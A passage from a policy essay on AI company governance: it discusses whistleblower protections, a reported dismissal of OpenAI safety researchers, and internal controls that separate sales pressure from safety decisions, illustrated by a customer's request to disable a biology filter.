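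The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an account manager who sees a customer hiding its plans probably doesn't qualify. It also defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a weaker self-harm filter for one profitable app would seldom count, even if it hurt people. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and granting an exception is usually legal. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, have a similar limit.

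OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a protected objection from a breach of confidence. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

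Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets such as unreleased models and security flaws, and a researcher can share too much for good reasons. But a company could also use a broad confidentiality policy to punish someone whose warnings it disliked. To judge, outsiders would need the messages to METR, the policy in force at the time, and especially examples of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information for commercial purposes, such as with a large customer. Nothing published so far connects the dismissals to a customer or the sales team.

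SB 53 may not have helped the researchers even if their warnings were correct, because it does not list private evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report. This is a serious gap if outside evaluators are meant to be one of the main checks on AI companies. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, employees who watched three colleagues lose their jobs may now tell evaluators less than they are allowed to, regardless of who was right about the policy.

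### One request from start to finish

Suppose a drug company spends $60 million a year with an AI supplier. It asks the supplier to turn off the biology filter for all 4,000 of the drug company's employees and mentions that its contract is up for renewal in three weeks. Each rule would affect a different step in how the supplier handles the request.

| Step | Rule | What changes | What could still go wrong |
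|---|---|---|---|
| The account manager records the request | Pay | She loses commission if she conceals a risk, not if she reports one | She still wants to keep the customer |
| A reviewer studies it | Separation | He sees the users and their work, but not the contract's value or renewal date | He recognises the customer's name |
| The reviewer decides | Pay for control staff | His bonus depends on the quality of past decisions | He owns company shares |
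| The head of sales appeals | Reserved authority | An executive without revenue targets decides and records the reasons | The customer calls the chief executive |
| The supplier tests the change | Outside evaluation | An evaluator attacks the weaker filter before anyone uses it | The supplier chose the evaluator |
| The reviewer still objects | Whistleblower protection | He can report a catastrophic risk without losing his job | The risk is serious but too small for the law |

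The reviewer might find a better option than approving or rejecting the whole request. Suppose he samples 500 blocked questions and finds that 450 were harmless and came from 200 toxicologists. An exception for them would remove 90% of the false alarms in the sample and keep the full filter for 95% of the company's employees. A reviewer who knew that $60 million depended on a decision within three weeks might have approved the whole request.

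Most existing outside rules would have little effect on this case. Anthropic's trust elects directors and would probably never hear of it. The EU code would matter if the weaker filter changed the supplier's assessment of a systemic risk, which is possible for a biology filter but unlikely for one on violent fiction. For most exceptions, protection therefore depends on the company's own rules about pay and about separating sales from safety decisions, which outsiders can't inspect.

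The most likely way around those rules is for the customer's chief executive to call the supplier's. The Pentagon negotiated directly with Amodei, so restrictions on account managers would have made no difference. A company could require its chief executive to put any instruction to overrule the reviewer in writing and report it to the board. This would not prevent the chief executive from overruling the reviewer, but it would create a record of who made the decision.

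Separation also deprives reviewers of information they need from salespeople. An account manager who has visited the laboratory may know that the toxicologists share one login, or that the research director's explanation of the project keeps changing. A reviewer who sees only a form will miss this and may refuse a careful customer or approve a careless one. Separation may have made the stock analysts' recommendations less informative, although other changes to the industry at the time may also have contributed.

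The supplier can keep much of this information if it tells the reviewer who the customer is but not how much the deal is worth. The reviewer could then question the toxicologists himself and ask the account manager what she saw, as long as she doesn't discuss the price. The 2003 settlement with the investment banks similarly let bankers and analysts discuss some subjects, but only with a lawyer or compliance officer present.
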